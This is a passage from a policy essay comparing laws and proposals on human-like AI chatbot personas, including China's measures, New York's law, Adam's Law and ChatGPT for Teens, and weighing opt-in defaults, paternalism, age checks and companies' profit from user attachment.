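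China's measures apply to adults directly. They cover services that simulate a human personality and sustain emotional interaction with the user, but not work assistants or question-answering tools that lack such interaction. Providers must not foster emotional dependence in users of any age, and must warn those who seem to be growing too dependent. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other human-like services. The measures do not set a default persona for assistants. Just Security notes that they are vague about what counts as sustained emotional interaction, and that three leading companies responded by removing custom personas.

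The table compares these laws with the proposals and with ChatGPT's version for teenagers.

| Scheme | Who starts with the restrictions | What lifts them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elgan's button | Everyone | The user presses it, at every use | Proposal |
| ARI's default | Minors | A verified guardian changes the setting | Proposal |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Users who seem to be minors | OpenAI classes the user as an adult | Running since August |
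| New York's law | Everyone | The company determines that the user is an adult | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Adam's Law | Minors, or everyone if the company doesn't check ages | The company determines that the user is an adult | Mostly starts 1 July 2027 |
| China's measures | Everyone, with stricter limits for minors | For the limits on minors, reaching the required age; for the ban on fostering dependence, nothing | In force since 15 July |

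The central idea of the opt-in proposal is that adults choose a human-like persona after reading about its risks, and none of the enacted laws works this way. Lawmakers have mostly used age as a stand-in for vulnerability. This prevents self-selection among minors, who cannot choose, but not among adults, so a lonely adult gets less protection than a 17-year-old who isn't lonely.

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model bill from January 2026, tries to protect users of all ages in another way. It sets no default persona but would require chatbots to state that they are not human before their first reply, every hour after that, and whenever a user asks. The bill was written for the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group.

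It does contain a strict definition of consent, which it applies to uses of personal data. The request must stand alone and use plain language, refusing must take no more steps than agreeing, and a company can't treat silence as consent. A law on human-like mode could borrow this definition, which would have ruled out much of what American banks did to get customers to opt in to overdraft cover.

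### Is a protective default paternalistic?

Critics can call an opt-in rule paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people's choices for their own good. They can argue that adults don't need a regulator's permission, or a warning label, to enjoy a friendly tone.

The usual answer is that every product has some default. Developers already choose a persona for their users, and most choose a warm one. Requiring a plain one would change who makes the choice and why, but the choice is made for users either way. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the current defaults simply reflect what users want.

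It is less convincing as a defence of a particular default. A company could avoid a default by showing new users two sample replies and asking which they prefer. This active choice would respect their wishes better but might protect fewer of them. If 60% picked the human-like persona and r were 5, the model's figure for harm avoided would be 12%. Supporters of a machine-like default must therefore argue that the extra protection is worth the extra pressure on people's choices.

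That pressure falls on everyone who wants the other persona, including people at no risk. Someone who opened an assistant five times a day and spent five seconds on Elgan's button each time would spend about two and a half hours a year on it. She would also see what she enjoys labeled "deception mode" every time. Age checks can also put privacy at risk. California's proposed standards for web users allow facial analysis and government ID, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* warns that the privacy risks differ by method.

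People who value AI companionship have a stronger complaint, because they can lose something they care about. Doubao and Qwen gave users about ten days' notice that custom personas would end. On the social platform Rednote, some users mourned personas modelled on dead relatives or partners. Others were angry at losing a companion they had talked to every day for two years and had come to see as a lover. They had built these characters themselves, so few can have thought there was a person behind them. They would have learned nothing from a warning that the companion was software, and the rule itself caused some users' grief.

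These users mainly object to having their companions withdrawn, and an opt-in rule would have let them keep those companions. Their complaint is still a reason not to make people opt in again at every use. It also suggests that existing users should be able to keep their persona during a long changeover, even though that would delay the rule's benefits.

These users' wish for a companion may have come partly from the product, as Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests. But using a plain model shapes preferences too, so if we dismiss a wish because a default helped to create it, we must also dismiss the contentment of people who have got used to a machine-like assistant.

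A better test is whether the user understood the choice. A protective default interferes very little with someone who has never thought about the matter, but it is hard to justify once a person has understood the risks and still wants the warmer persona. This favours letting adults control the setting, with one clear explanation and a choice that the assistant remembers. Elgan's button, which resets at every use, may help someone in a crisis, but it makes everyone else repeat a choice they have already made.

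Few people object in principle to paternalism toward minors, but they disagree about who should exercise it. New York and California overrule parents as well as children when they forbid chatbots from claiming to have emotions. Minors seem to lose little from this, since a chatbot can still be kind and encouraging without saying it has feelings. New York's ban on "personal opinions" is harder to defend, because a strict reading could stop a chatbot from telling a 17-year-old which of two essays is better.

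### Companies profit from attachment

Companies have a stake in the setting, which weakens the autonomy argument for letting them choose it. On the day OpenAI launched the teenage version of ChatGPT, Elgan (2026) argued in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that it proved the company could switch off the features that foster attachment and had chosen not to for adults. He believes the reason is profit, since attached users are less likely to move to a rival and spend more time with the product, which makes a subscription more attractive and exposes them to more advertising.

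Profit is a real incentive, but Elgan overstates his case when he calls it the only possible explanation. OpenAI may think adults are entitled to a warmer assistant, and many clearly want one. Adults can also choose a plainer style from ChatGPT's menu. The evidence that warmth harms the average adult is weak enough that a company could doubt it in good faith.

The profit motive matters most after an opt-in rule takes effect. Users who choose human-like mode would be those most likely to form a bond, so a company would have good reason to make that mode as absorbing as possible. ByteDance's response to the Chinese rule suggests this could happen. It removed companionship from its general assistant and directed users who wanted it to a product built only for companionship.

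A law could limit human-like mode as well as the default, for instance by banning appeals to guilt when a user tries to leave. It could also make companies pay for the harm. Under the bill that Winters and colleagues drafted, a company would be liable for any injury its chatbot caused, even if the company had taken all reasonable care. It would then have less to gain from an intense human-like mode. But a user would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury. That would be difficult for someone who had grown lonelier over a year, because a court could not easily tell whether the chatbot had led her to withdraw from her friends or she had turned to it after they drifted away.
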